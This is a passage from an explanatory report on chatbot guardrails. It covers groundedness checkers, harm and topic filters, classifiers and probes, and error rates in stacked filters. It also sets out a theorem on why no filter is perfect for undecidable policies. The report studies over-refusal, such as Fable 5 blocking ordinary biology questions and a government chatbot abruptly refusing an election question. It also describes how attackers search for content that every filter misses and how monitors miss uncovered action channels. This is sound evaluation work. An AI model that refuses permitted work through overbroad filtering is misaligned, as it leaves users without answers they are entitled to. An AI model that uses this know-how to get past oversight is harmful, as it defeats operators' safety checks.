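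| Middle | 85% | 5% | 900 | 53% | 0.8% |
| Strict | 95% | 20% | 2,375 | 80% | 0.3% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one blocks another 50 bad answers and another 1,425 good ones. That might be right for advice on drug doses, but a council would probably have to answer many of those 1,425 questions by phone.

False blocks also make up a larger share of all blocks as the chatbot improves. If only 1% of answers are bad, the middle setting catches 85 of them and wrongly blocks 495 good ones, so about 85% of its blocks are mistakes. The assumption that 5% of answers are bad is fairly low for current models. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara on which the newest models from four leading developers added unsupported material to between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries. Short answers to simple questions may have fewer errors.

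But the 5% false-flag rate is optimistic. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore rejected about 15% of supported claims and caught 91% of unsupported ones. If those rates applied to whole answers, GauntletScore would block 1,889 of the 10,000, three-quarters of them wrongly, and 0.6% of the delivered answers would be bad.

Blocking a whole answer because of one flagged claim makes the checker's false flags a bigger problem. If an answer contains five supported claims and the checker wrongly flags each with a probability of 5%, it has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of flagging at least one. This assumes the mistakes are independent, which they probably aren't, so the real figure may be lower. To keep false blocks at 5% for such answers, the checker could wrongly flag only about 1% of supported claims. It would often be better to remove the flagged sentence, or to show the resident the council's page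 instead of the answer.

Operators can also send doubtful cases to a better checker. When Do Rosario and Atef accepted only Jev's most confident verdicts, which covered 35% of the claims, Jev let through 2% of the unsupported claims in that group. They then simulated passing Jev's less confident cases to GPT-6 Astra, which cut the cost to about a third of using GPT-6 Astra for everything. The combination had similar balanced accuracy but let through 19% of unsupported claims, against 14% for GPT-6 Astra alone. Passing on the same number of cases chosen at random worked about as well.

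### The parking permit again

When the council's page gives £52 and the model answers £45 from training, a checker should stop the answer because the page contradicts it. The checker does most to limit the harm from outdated training knowledge in cases like this. It could still miss the error if the page reads "£52, up from £45", because the wrong number then appears in the source.

If the search missed the page with the price and the model answers £52 from memory, the checker should block that answer too, even though it is correct. Otherwise the council can't promise residents that every answer has support in its pages.

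If the page and the answer both give £52, the answer passes, wherever the model got the price. The van permit is a harder case, because the page has nothing about vans and a strict checker might reject the answer for that reason.

A groundedness check might also have stopped GOV.UK Chat's claim that tax-free childcare has no income limit. If the supplied passages included the limit, they contradicted the claim. If they left it out, they didn't support the claim, although a lenient checker might have accepted it because the passages listed no limit.

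An answer can be grounded in the documents and still omit something the user needs. If the page gives a price of £52 but makes permits free for people over 75, "A permit costs £52" follows from the page but misleads someone aged 80. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and is told only that the company "faced challenges". That answer is fully grounded, so the benchmark uses a separate check to disqualify answers that don't address the request. AWS's relevance score has a similar purpose, but a relevant answer can still leave out an important exception.

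A groundedness checker also cannot find errors in the documents. If a page lists an outdated price, the checker will approve that price and may block the correct one.

### The checker's own training knowledge

A checker's training knowledge can affect its verdict. If the page gives no price but the checker learned in training that permits cost £52, it may accept that claim even when instructed to use only the evidence. The benchmarks record only whether a checker's verdict was right, so they don't show how often its training knowledge caused a wrong one.

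Another risk is that a model checking its own answers may favor them. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which covers the benchmark's first version, reports that judges scored their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. But in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), two other judges ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash as the model with the fewest unsupported answers, while Gemini itself ranked a competitor slightly higher.

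A second checker from another company helps less than one might expect, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Of 198 unsupported claims, Jev missed 23% and GPT-6 Astra missed 14%. Both models missed the same 24 claims, or 12% of the total. If their errors were unrelated, that overlap would have been about 3%.

### Delay, and answers shown as they are written

A small checker adds little delay. Rathmayr and colleagues timed LettuceDetect at 53 to 81 milliseconds per answer on a fast graphics chip, compared with an average of 10.7 seconds for GOV.UK Chat. Methods that generate several more answers from the chatbot and compare them take seconds. Microsoft offers a fast mode for live use and recommends a slower one, which explains each flag, for development.

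Checking is harder if the chatbot shows each word as the model writes it, because a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence. The software can hold back each sentence until it passes, which makes the text appear in bursts. It then needs a rule for what to do when the fourth sentence fails and the resident has already read three. A later sentence can also change the meaning of an earlier one, for example by adding that the price applies only to a first car.

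### Reading the model's internal activity

A checker that reads only text can't determine whether £52 came from the page or from the model's training. Some researchers have tried to distinguish the two by measuring the model's internal activity as it writes. *InterpDetect* (2025) describes ReDeEP as the first method of this kind for chatbots that use retrieval. ReDeEP gives each token two scores. The document score measures how closely the token resembles the parts of the documents that certain attention heads focused on. The training-knowledge score measures how much certain feed-forward layers changed the model's prediction. A high training-knowledge score with a low document score suggests an unsupported claim.

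The difficulty is choosing the heads and layers, which have to be picked again for each model and set of data. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, avoid most of this. To measure use of the documents, they replace the real documents with random ones and calculate how much the probabilities for the next token change. To measure use of training knowledge, they track how late in the stack of layers the model settles on its final choice, on the theory that a late decision means the layers are adding more of their own information. They combine the two as

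H = λ × I − (1 − λ) × E

where I is the training-knowledge score, E is the document score, and λ is a weight that they set to 0.5. The score for an answer is the average of H over its tokens, and a high score marks the answer as suspect.

On RAGTruth answers by Llama-2-13B, LUMINA scored 0.857 on the ranking scale and ReDeEP scored 0.806. On answers by the newer Llama-3-8B, they were about level, with LUMINA at 0.745 and ReDeEP at 0.750. These scores measure how well the methods find unsupported answers, which isn't the same as finding answers that came from training.

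Yeh and colleagues also tested whether their scores measure what they should. As expected, the document score was higher and the training-knowledge score was lower when the model had documents than when it had none. But these were averages over more than 65,000 tokens, so they don't establish that the score can identify the source of a single price. A stricter test would use answers whose origin is known, like those Abbas and colleagues produced by changing dates in the passages.

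Both methods need access to a model's internals, which many commercial services withhold. Newer detectors avoid this problem by using a separate, open model to read the finished answer. Rathmayr and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of such readers. The classifiers scored between 0.879 and 0.894 on RAGTruth, while asking the same readers whether the answer was unsupported scored 0.728 at best. The readers' internal activity therefore contained useful information that was missing from their stated verdicts. Combining the largest reader's classifier with LettuceDetect raised the score to 0.924.

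*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) checks individual words with a separate reader. The reader processes the answer once with the documents and once without, and the method measures how much the reader's internal representation of each word changes. A word whose representation hardly changes is suspect, unless it depends on an earlier part of the answer that did change. With one reader, CORTEX scored 0.937 at picking out unsupported words on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, against 0.908 for the next-best method.

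| Method | Whose activity it reads | What else it needs | Evidence about the writer's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | The model that wrote the answer | A choice of heads and layers for each model | Indirect |
| LUMINA | The writer, or another model | Random documents for comparison | Indirect, and only when it reads the writer |
| Classifier from *Grounding Probes* | A separate open model | About 15,000 answers marked by people | None |
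| CORTEX | A separate open model | Answers with the unsupported words marked | None |

A separate reader can improve a check for support, but it can't show where the writer got a claim, because it receives only the text. LUMINA has the same limit when it uses a different model as the reader, although Yeh and colleagues found that it often detected unsupported answers about as well that way. GDS, which uses Claude without access to its internals, could therefore add a separate reader to check whether the guidance supports GOV.UK Chat's answers, but this wouldn't show whether the answers depend on the guidance.

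## Screening for topic and harm

A groundedness checker compares an answer with the documents, but most other filters don't receive the documents. They check whether a question or answer is acceptable, usually based on its subject or whether it could help somebody do harm. GOV.UK Chat's jailbreak check and question router are both examples.

### The case for filters on both sides

The argument for checking both the question and the answer has four premises: the filter is separate from the model, the operator can replace and audit it, it can apply the operator's own policy, and an output filter checks the model's answer regardless of how the question looked. Each premise is broadly true but has exceptions.

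Separation matters because safety training makes harmful replies less likely without ruling them out. The usual remedy, as Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) describe it in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, is to have a separate model check everything that goes into and comes out of the chatbot's model. The checking model has its own weights, so it may catch a request that the chatbot's model would have answered. But it has to read everything the chatbot's model does, and by their account, Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. The cheapest filters avoid this expense by reusing numbers that the chatbot's model has already computed. They give up much of the separation, since they need access to the model's internals, and developers have to train a new filter for every model.

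Replacing a filter is much easier than retraining a large model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected many false blocks and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. When the model returned worldwide in July after an interruption, it had a new classifier that might cause further false blocks (Montti, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). In August, the company cut biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

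A filter is also easier to audit if it records why it stopped something. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open filter that returns a verdict, the main policy category the text violates, a confidence score for that category, and any other categories that apply. An operator can then count misses and false blocks for each category and send doubtful cases to a person.

That helps the operator, but outsiders can only audit blocks they can see. Fable 5's system card, the technical document Anthropic published with it, disclosed interventions that make the model less effective at helping people build frontier language models. Willison (2026) states the objection in the title *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or a safeguard weakened it.

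Operators can usually write the policy themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard model, for example, reads the operator's rules in its prompt and reasons about whether a text breaks them. A general model may not do this job at all. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, excluded some models from its main analysis because they often refused to judge the material, at rates from 12.7% to 93.8%. OpenAI's two general gpt-oss models mostly returned nothing. An operator has to decide in advance how the software should handle a missing verdict, since treating it as a pass would let through the worst material.

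An output filter has the advantage of not needing to recognise a bad question. If the council's chatbot gives a rude reply to a polite resident, only a check on the reply can stop it. But many replies are unclear without the question. For example, "Yes, up to three a day" could be about visitor permits or painkillers.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy at Anthropic, replacing separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with its question. Red-teamers found serious failures about half as often, at 0.0089 per thousand queries, down from 0.0187. These rates are based on only 13 failures in one system and 2 in the other, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

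### How a filter scores a text

A filter for topic or harm usually gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and blocks any text whose score reaches a threshold. The score can come from a general model, a smaller model trained as a classifier, or a linear probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity.

A probe is the easiest to write down. It multiplies each of the model's internal numbers, a₁, a₂ and so on, by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

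z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here the w's are the probe's weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the text is harmful. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training sets the weights so that harmful examples get high totals and harmless ones get low totals.

The probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system produces a new score with each token, so it can stop an answer partway through. The researchers made it much more accurate by changing its training in two ways. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger a block. They also gave most weight to the highest-scoring parts of an exchange and almost none to a harmless opening, because a label such as "harmful" covers the whole exchange.

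As with a groundedness checker, a threshold that reduces misses increases false blocks, so the right setting depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Missing a request for help with a weapon could do far more harm than unnecessarily refusing a question about parking.

### The Jev study

TypeSafe AI makes Jev, the decision model mentioned earlier as a groundedness checker. Jev answers in a few hundred milliseconds, according to Waehner (2026) in *How System One Models Like Jev Change Enterprise AI Architecture*. It already has several rivals, including a service from OpenAI.

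In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (November 2026), Cognetti and Krishnamachari measured the effect of putting Jev in front of a chatbot model. They used 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. All of the safe prompts and 200 of the harmful ones came from XSTest, which pairs dangerous questions with harmless ones that look similar. The other 520 harmful prompts came from AdvBench, an older collection of blatantly harmful requests.

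Without a filter, the model answered 527 of the 720 harmful prompts (73.2%). With Jev as an input filter and a threshold of 0.5, it answered 17 (2.4%). The number of safe prompts that got no answer rose from 3 of 250 (1.2%) to 27 (10.8%).

The model behind the filter was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is tiny and refuses very little by itself. A current commercial model would refuse many of these prompts without help, so a filter would have less to stop. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered answers to harmful prompts and judged 6 safe, so the count of answers also overstates the harm. The false block rate would probably be lower with ordinary users, since few of them ask questions designed to look dangerous.

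The researchers also tried a tiered version with an output check. It blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and let through those that scored below 0.3. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer, and Jev scored it without seeing the question. The table compares this version with the simple input filter and includes thresholds that the researchers later tuned on the same prompts.

| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts not answered | Prompts needing an output check |
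|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | None |
| Input filter, threshold 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | None |
| Input filter, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | None |
| Tiered, original thresholds | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Tiered, retuned thresholds | 3.8% | 4.0% | 2.9% |

The tiered version stopped 10 safe prompts instead of 27. Raising the simple filter's threshold to 0.765 achieved the same reduction and let fewer harmful prompts through than the tiered version did. Most of the tiered version's benefit came from blocking fewer prompts at the input, which doesn't require an output check.

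The output check contributed little. With the original tiers and no output check, the model would have answered 47 harmful prompts and left 4 safe ones unanswered. With the check, it answered 40 harmful prompts and left 10 safe ones unanswered, so the check stopped seven answers to harmful prompts and six to safe ones.

Two prompts help explain the mixed result. "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, so the simple filter blocked it, but the tiered version delivered the answer because the answer scored only 0.03. A question about the best way to choke an opponent in judo scored 0.88 and its answer scored 0.80, so both versions blocked it. The harmful XSTest prompts scored 0.87 on average, so a threshold high enough to let the judo question through would also have let through many of them.

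Testing on AdvBench makes the filter look more effective than it is. The AdvBench prompts scored 0.98 on average, so Jev caught nearly all of them across a wide range of thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, the model answered 2 of the 520 AdvBench prompts, compared with 15 of the 200 harmful prompts from XSTest. An operator who tested only on blatant requests like AdvBench's could set the threshold far too high without noticing.

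Thresholds also don't transfer perfectly between sets of prompts. The researchers used 60% of the prompts to choose a threshold that left at most 10% of safe ones unanswered, but it left 14% of the safe ones unanswered among the remaining prompts. The best tiered version on that split used no output check. This was a single split with about a hundred safe prompts, but it's a good reason to choose a threshold on one sample of real questions and test it on another. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, also warns against accepting the default of 0.5 without checking it.

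Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted how often the tiered version needed a second check but didn't measure the delay or the cost. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), from the software company Red Hat, compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety, cost and delay. Benchmark Heaven, a site that is still a work in progress, gives a rough idea of price in *Jev-class models* (2026). It lists Jev at about $0.04 per thousand decisions and GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model, at about $0.24, though Luna scored higher for decision quality, 97 against 90. Either price is small compared with the cost of generating a long answer.

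### What the laboratories report

AI companies report much lower false block rates from real use than 10.8%. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system on real Claude traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which recorded the system's decisions without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. They report the following figures for four designs.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Real queries refused |
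|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A smaller classifier first, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe first, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the last design needs about 1% as much computing as running the model itself. The refusal rate includes any correct refusals, so the design wrongly blocked at most 0.05% of real queries, or 50 in every 100,000.

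Anthropic compares this rate with 0.38% for its original classifiers. But an updated version of the original design, shown in the table's first row, refused only 0.073%. Most of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore came before the new designs, which mainly helped by using less compute and catching more harmful exchanges.

The filters in the table also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few people ask Claude about anything close to those subjects, which makes a low refusal rate easier to achieve. A filter that also covers violence, fraud and medical advice would receive many more borderline questions.

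Running the more compute-intensive check on only some queries saves compute. If the first check uses c₁ per query, the second uses c₂, and the first sends on a share e of the queries, the average compute per query is c₁ + e × c₂. In the third design, the smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and sent on about 10% of queries. Taking the larger classifier's compute as 1, the average was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the first check accounted for about 77% of it. The fourth design used a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it reuses work the model has already done. This removed most of the remaining compute, and the design sent on 5.5% of queries.

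Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who are designing a chip for small models such as filters, describe similar arrangements at other companies, drawing on the companies' reports. Google DeepMind uses probes to screen Gemini traffic for help with cyberattacks, and the probes refer about 8% of traffic to a language model. The combination did better than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. For GPT-5's thinking models, OpenAI described a fast classifier that detects biology content and a slower reasoning model that then decides whether the user may see the answer. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring whenever the model uses tools outside the company, and reports that this takes significant computing power.

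A filter can also be fast. Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models, which screen text for attempts to manipulate a chatbot, take about 19 and 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens. Some companies avoid that delay by running a check in the background, but then the user may have read the answer before the check finishes.

Fable 5 shows how far refusal rates can rise when a company wants a wide safety margin. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that, at launch, Anthropic said the model's filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The company did not say how many of those were false blocks. A session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, but it clearly reflects much more caution. Anthropic described the filters at the time as stricter than ideal. It reports fewer false blocks for the later Fable 5.1 than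 for Fable 5 at launch, though Fable 5.1's filters are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

False blocks frustrate users and can also cost them money. Anthropic charges for requests that certain filters stop before the model has written anything, to discourage organised attempts to probe those filters. As of September 2026, it did this only for biology and two other categories, in which it reports the fewest false blocks.

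### Limits on topic

A harm filter would let the council's chatbot write a poem, explain a tax return or recommend a restaurant, but a topic filter blocks such requests. The operator can either list the forbidden subjects or list the permitted ones and refuse everything else. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues favour the second approach. They compare it with computer security, where administrators block access by default and allow only what each user needs. An operator can never list every unwanted subject, but a council knows roughly what services it provides.

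One study tested several ways of making two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, answer questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics and refuse all others. Prompt instructions were largely ineffective and often made the permitted answers worse. Further training on the permitted subjects worked better, but only modestly reduced accuracy on other subjects.

Classifiers that read the models' internal activity did best, distinguishing permitted from forbidden questions with more than 90% accuracy at the most effective layers. Refusing the questions they flagged greatly reduced off-topic answers and hardly affected answers to permitted questions, especially with the larger model.

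These are weak tests of what an instruction can do today. Both models are very small, and larger ones follow instructions much better. Before any changes, the two small models got only 33% and 48% of the permitted questions right, on a test where guessing gives about 25%. Separating physics from history is also much easier than separating a council's parking rules from parking law in general.

The results agree with earlier work by Yunis and colleagues, which Delcourt and colleagues summarise. In that study, classifiers on internal activity were good at rejecting off-topic questions but also refused more permitted ones. A method called circuit breakers, combined with further training, held up best against unfamiliar questions and attempts to get round it. Circuit breakers aren't strictly part of a guardrail layer, because they change the model itself so that unwanted subjects disrupt its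 internal activity.

More recent evidence comes mainly from deployed systems, where topic detection is often a first step towards detecting harm. OpenAI's fast biology classifier only has to recognise the subject, because a second model makes the harder judgement. Anthropic's launch settings for Fable 5 came close to screening by subject alone. The 85% cut two months later suggests that a broad ban on a subject can catch many acceptable questions.

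The council would have the same trouble on a smaller scale. If a resident visiting a dying parent asks about parking near the hospital, a filter might classify the question as medical. A filter would probably pass "How much is a permit in Leeds?" because it is about parking, even though the answer is on another council's pages. If the model replies with a price for Leeds, it almost certainly learned the figure in training.

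A topic filter limits which questions the chatbot answers, but not what each answer draws on. It can still reduce the number of answers from training knowledge, because the documents rarely cover off-topic questions and the model has little else to use for them. Suppose residents ask a chatbot with no topic filter 1,000 questions, of which 100 are off-topic. If it answers all the off-topic questions from training, and 5% of its other 900 answers also contain a claim from training, then 145 answers draw on training (100 + 45).

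A filter that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of question lets through 10 off-topic questions and 810 on-topic ones. The number of answers with a claim from training falls to about 50, which is a large improvement, but the filter also refuses 90 questions it should have allowed. A resident whose ordinary parking question gets through still has the same 5% chance of getting such a claim, because the filter doesn't change the answers to questions it allows.

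### America.gov and the 2020 election

America.gov, the US government's chatbot, is a public example of a chatbot suddenly changing what it would discuss. President Trump launched it on 29 September 2026 to help people find government information and services. Gounder (2026) reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it promised "simple answers only from official government sources".

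*US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes how the chatbot changed its answer to whether there had been widespread voter fraud in the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. On the first day, it answered that official federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections".

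Nobody outside the government has established what caused the change. The White House said only that updates to America.gov would continue. The developers could have added an input filter for questions about elections, an output filter for answers about them, or a line to the system prompt, any of which could produce the same refusal. A model can also give different replies to the same question without any change to the system, but that is a less likely explanation for a switch from a direct answer to a flat refusal.

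If there was a new rule, it was narrow or unevenly applied. On the same day as the refusal, the chatbot still cited official price data to contradict Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever.

The refusal doesn't show where the first day's answer came from. The chatbot may have taken it from a government page that the search supplied. But any recent model would also have learned about the election in training, including what federal officials concluded, and could have written the same sentence without the page. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed the early answers and found that government records generally supported them, which is consistent with either source.

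The government could investigate by changing the pages supplied to the model and asking again, as in the £61 parking test, but it would have to switch off any topic filter first. Outsiders could no longer even compare further answers about the election once the chatbot refused to give them. A refusal also does not change the model's weights, so on the second day the model would still contain whatever it had learned about 2020.

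### Two filters in a row

Operators often use several filters on the theory that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on whether the filters make the same mistakes. If A and B are two filters, the chance that both miss a harmful text is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose filters A and B each miss 10% of harmful texts. If their errors are independent, B also misses 10% of the texts that got past A, so together they miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If their errors coincide, B misses everything that A missed, and together they still miss 10%. If B misses 40% of the texts that got past A, together they miss 4%. An operator therefore can't work out the combined miss rate from each filter's separate rate, and has to test both on the same texts.

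The rule for combining the verdicts also matters. The software blocks a text if at least one filter flags it under an "either" rule, but only if both do under a "both" rule. This table assumes that each filter misses 10% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones.

| Rule | Misses if errors are independent | Misses if errors coincide | False blocks if errors are independent | False blocks if errors coincide |
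|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter can block | 1% | 10% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Both filters must flag | 19% | 10% | 0.25% | 5% |

The "either" rule nearly doubles false blocks when the errors are independent. The "both" rule almost eliminates them but misses many more harmful texts. A two-stage system that sends only suspicious cases to a second check works much like the "both" rule, so its developers set the first check to flag far more than they intend to block. The extra false flags use some computing, but a text that the first check misses never reaches the second.

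Real filters often share errors. When Jev and GPT-6 Astra checked the same claims against documents, they both missed the same claim about four times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The tiered version in the Jev study used the same model for both checks. Its output check read 36 answers to harmful prompts that had scored in the middle range, and stopped only 7. Some of the other 29 may have been harmless, but a second filter with a 10% miss rate would have stopped far more.

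Filters that work from different evidence should make fewer of the same errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on harmful exchanges, a probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's also stopped more of those exchanges than combining the two classifiers. These results support mixing types of filter, though only an operator with access to the model's internals can use a probe.

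People who try to evade a filter look for content that every layer misses, so miss rates from ordinary use understate how often they will succeed.

Extra layers also can't help with an error that none of them can detect. If the model recalls £52 from training and the council's page gives the same figure, the topic filter, the harm filter and the groundedness checker will all pass the answer. Each layer misses every such case, so the combined miss rate is 1 × 1 × 1, or 100%.

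## Whether a perfect filter is possible

Every filter that researchers have measured lets some bad text through and blocks some good text. Better engineering usually reduces both kinds of mistake, and for some rules it could eliminate them. For other rules, nobody can build a perfect filter, however much data or computing power they have. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a theorem that separates the two cases.

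### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem, a generator is a program that writes a text from a prompt and a seed, which fixes the program's random choices. A policy is a set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and the generator's output and always returns either "block" or "pass". A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any text and correctly determine, in finite time, whether the policy forbids it.

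A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, by blocking everything or passing everything. According to the theorem, if the generator can produce every finite text, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many texts.

Half of the proof is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose that a perfect guard exists. We can use it to decide whether the policy forbids a given text. The guard also needs a prompt, and it only has to be right about texts that the generator could write in reply to that prompt. So we first run the generator on every combination of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until one produces the text. This search always ends, because the generator can produce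 every text. We then give the guard that prompt and the text, and use its output as the answer. This works for any text, so the policy is decidable.

A similar argument shows that if the policy is undecidable, this procedure must make infinitely many mistakes. If it gave the wrong verdict on only finitely many texts, say twelve, someone could list those texts with the right verdicts and check the list first. The list and the procedure together would then decide the policy, which is impossible. If a guard never misses a forbidden text, all of its mistakes are false blocks.

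The limit applies even if the guard is itself a language model, however capable. For any undecidable policy, a guard that makes random choices will still be wrong at least half the time on at least one output.

### Rules that a filter can and can't enforce perfectly

A filter can enforce a list of banned phrases perfectly by reading the text once from start to finish. The rule can take some account of context, for example by banning a word unless a particular word immediately follows it. But a filter that enforces the list perfectly may still serve the list's purpose poorly. A filter with a list of insults will pass an insult that isn't on the list and block a complaint that quotes a listed insult.

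In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails a developer builds. A policy that simply lists phrases a prompt may not contain is a counterexample, because a short program can enforce it against everyone. The proof, published in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's work on unprovable statements. The statement it shows to be unprovable is that every program able to output a given prompt exceeds a certain length, and a filter doesn't need to prove this to recognise a forbidden prompt. NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the filters is sensible, but the theorem doesn't support it.

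No filter can block every false statement of arithmetic and pass every true one. A filter can easily check a single calculation, such as 17 × 3 = 51. The limit comes from statements about all whole numbers, such as that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Gödel's 1931 theorem implies that no algorithm can list all the true statements of this kind and no false ones, which a perfect filter would make possible. The limit depends on allowing both addition and multiplication. An algorithm can decide whether any statement that uses only addition is true.

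The halting problem makes the behaviour of programs undecidable. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a program never deletes anything and we add an instruction at the end to delete a file, the new program deletes the file exactly when the original stops. A filter that could always tell whether a program will delete a file would therefore solve the halting problem. A filter can decide the narrower question of whether a program deletes the file within its first million steps, by running it that far in a safe place.

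Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had already applied this reasoning to chatbots that write code. They used Rice's theorem, which extends the halting problem to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. Amer and colleagues add the exact dividing line and cover truth as well as programs.

A chatbot's message can also cause harm through a reader who acts on it. If the reader carries out any program the message contains, exactly and with unlimited time and memory, no filter can perfectly identify the messages that lead to a harmful action. People don't behave like that, so this doesn't prove that a perfect filter for harmful persuasion is impossible.

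### Stopping an action instead of judging a text

Some chatbots can also take actions, such as issuing refunds. Suppose the council forbids its chatbot to refund more than £100. A monitor, which is software that sees each action just before it happens and can stop it, can enforce this rule perfectly. It allows every refund up to £100 and stops the first one above that.

A filter that reads a program's text has to predict whether the program will ever issue such a refund, and no algorithm can do that correctly for every program. The monitor doesn't have to predict this, because it checks each action when the program attempts it. This works only if the council can define the forbidden action precisely and the monitor can see and stop every action. For example, it wouldn't stop a refund made through a second payment system that it doesn't cover.

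A monitor has no such advantage when the action is sending text. To decide whether to block an answer, it has to evaluate the text, just as a filter would. A chatbot that only answers questions, like GOV.UK Chat, takes no other action for the user.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem counts the texts a filter gets wrong and doesn't measure how often the filter is wrong in use. A filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts that no chatbot will ever write. Suppose that 50,000 different answers make up 99% of what the council's chatbot produces. A filter could store those answers with the right verdicts, pass the acceptable ones and block every other text. It would have no misses and would wrongly block at most 1% of answers. Amer and colleagues prove that such a filter exists for every policy and for any rate of false blocks above zero. But no single method can compile the verdicts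 for every undecidable policy, and real chatbots vary their wording so much that the list would have to be enormous.

So the theorem doesn't show that filters are useless, or even inaccurate. The error rates of groundedness checkers and harm filters have to be measured.

A low average error rate doesn't protect against somebody who looks for the errors on purpose. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound:

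expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the minimum cost of such an output. If one question in 1,000 comes from an attacker, a tenth of attacks succeed, and each success costs the council at least £5,000, the expected loss is at least 0.001 × 0.1 × £5,000, or 50p per question. This lower bound holds however well the filter works for ordinary residents, and it also applies to decidable policies if the filter is imperfect.

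### Whether real chatbots meet the assumptions

The assumption that replies can be any length does not hold for real chatbots. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is limited to about 128,000 tokens per reply, and Anthropic lists the same limit for its other current models. The number of possible replies is therefore finite, and a table listing the right verdict for each would be a perfect filter.

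A table of every possible reply would be too large to write, since with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the number of replies would have about 640,000 digits. But a short program may still be a perfect filter for a particular policy and length. Amer and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out. They prove only that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take any length limit and produce the right filter for it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their use of Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to texts of bounded length, but they cite decades of trouble with virus detection as a sign that the problem is hard in practice anyway.

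The other assumption, that the model can produce every text, is harder to test. It depends partly on how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) took text by human writers and checked which of its tokens five open models could have chosen. When the software kept only the ten most likely tokens, it excluded about 18% of the tokens the writers had used. When it kept the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, it excluded about 8%. Changing only the temperature, which makes the choice more or less random, doesn't rule out any token.

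These figures describe how a model continues one particular passage, so they don't settle the matter. The theorem only requires that, for each text, some prompt leads the model to produce it. A user can often get an unlikely sentence by asking the model to repeat it, though nobody has shown that this works for every text.

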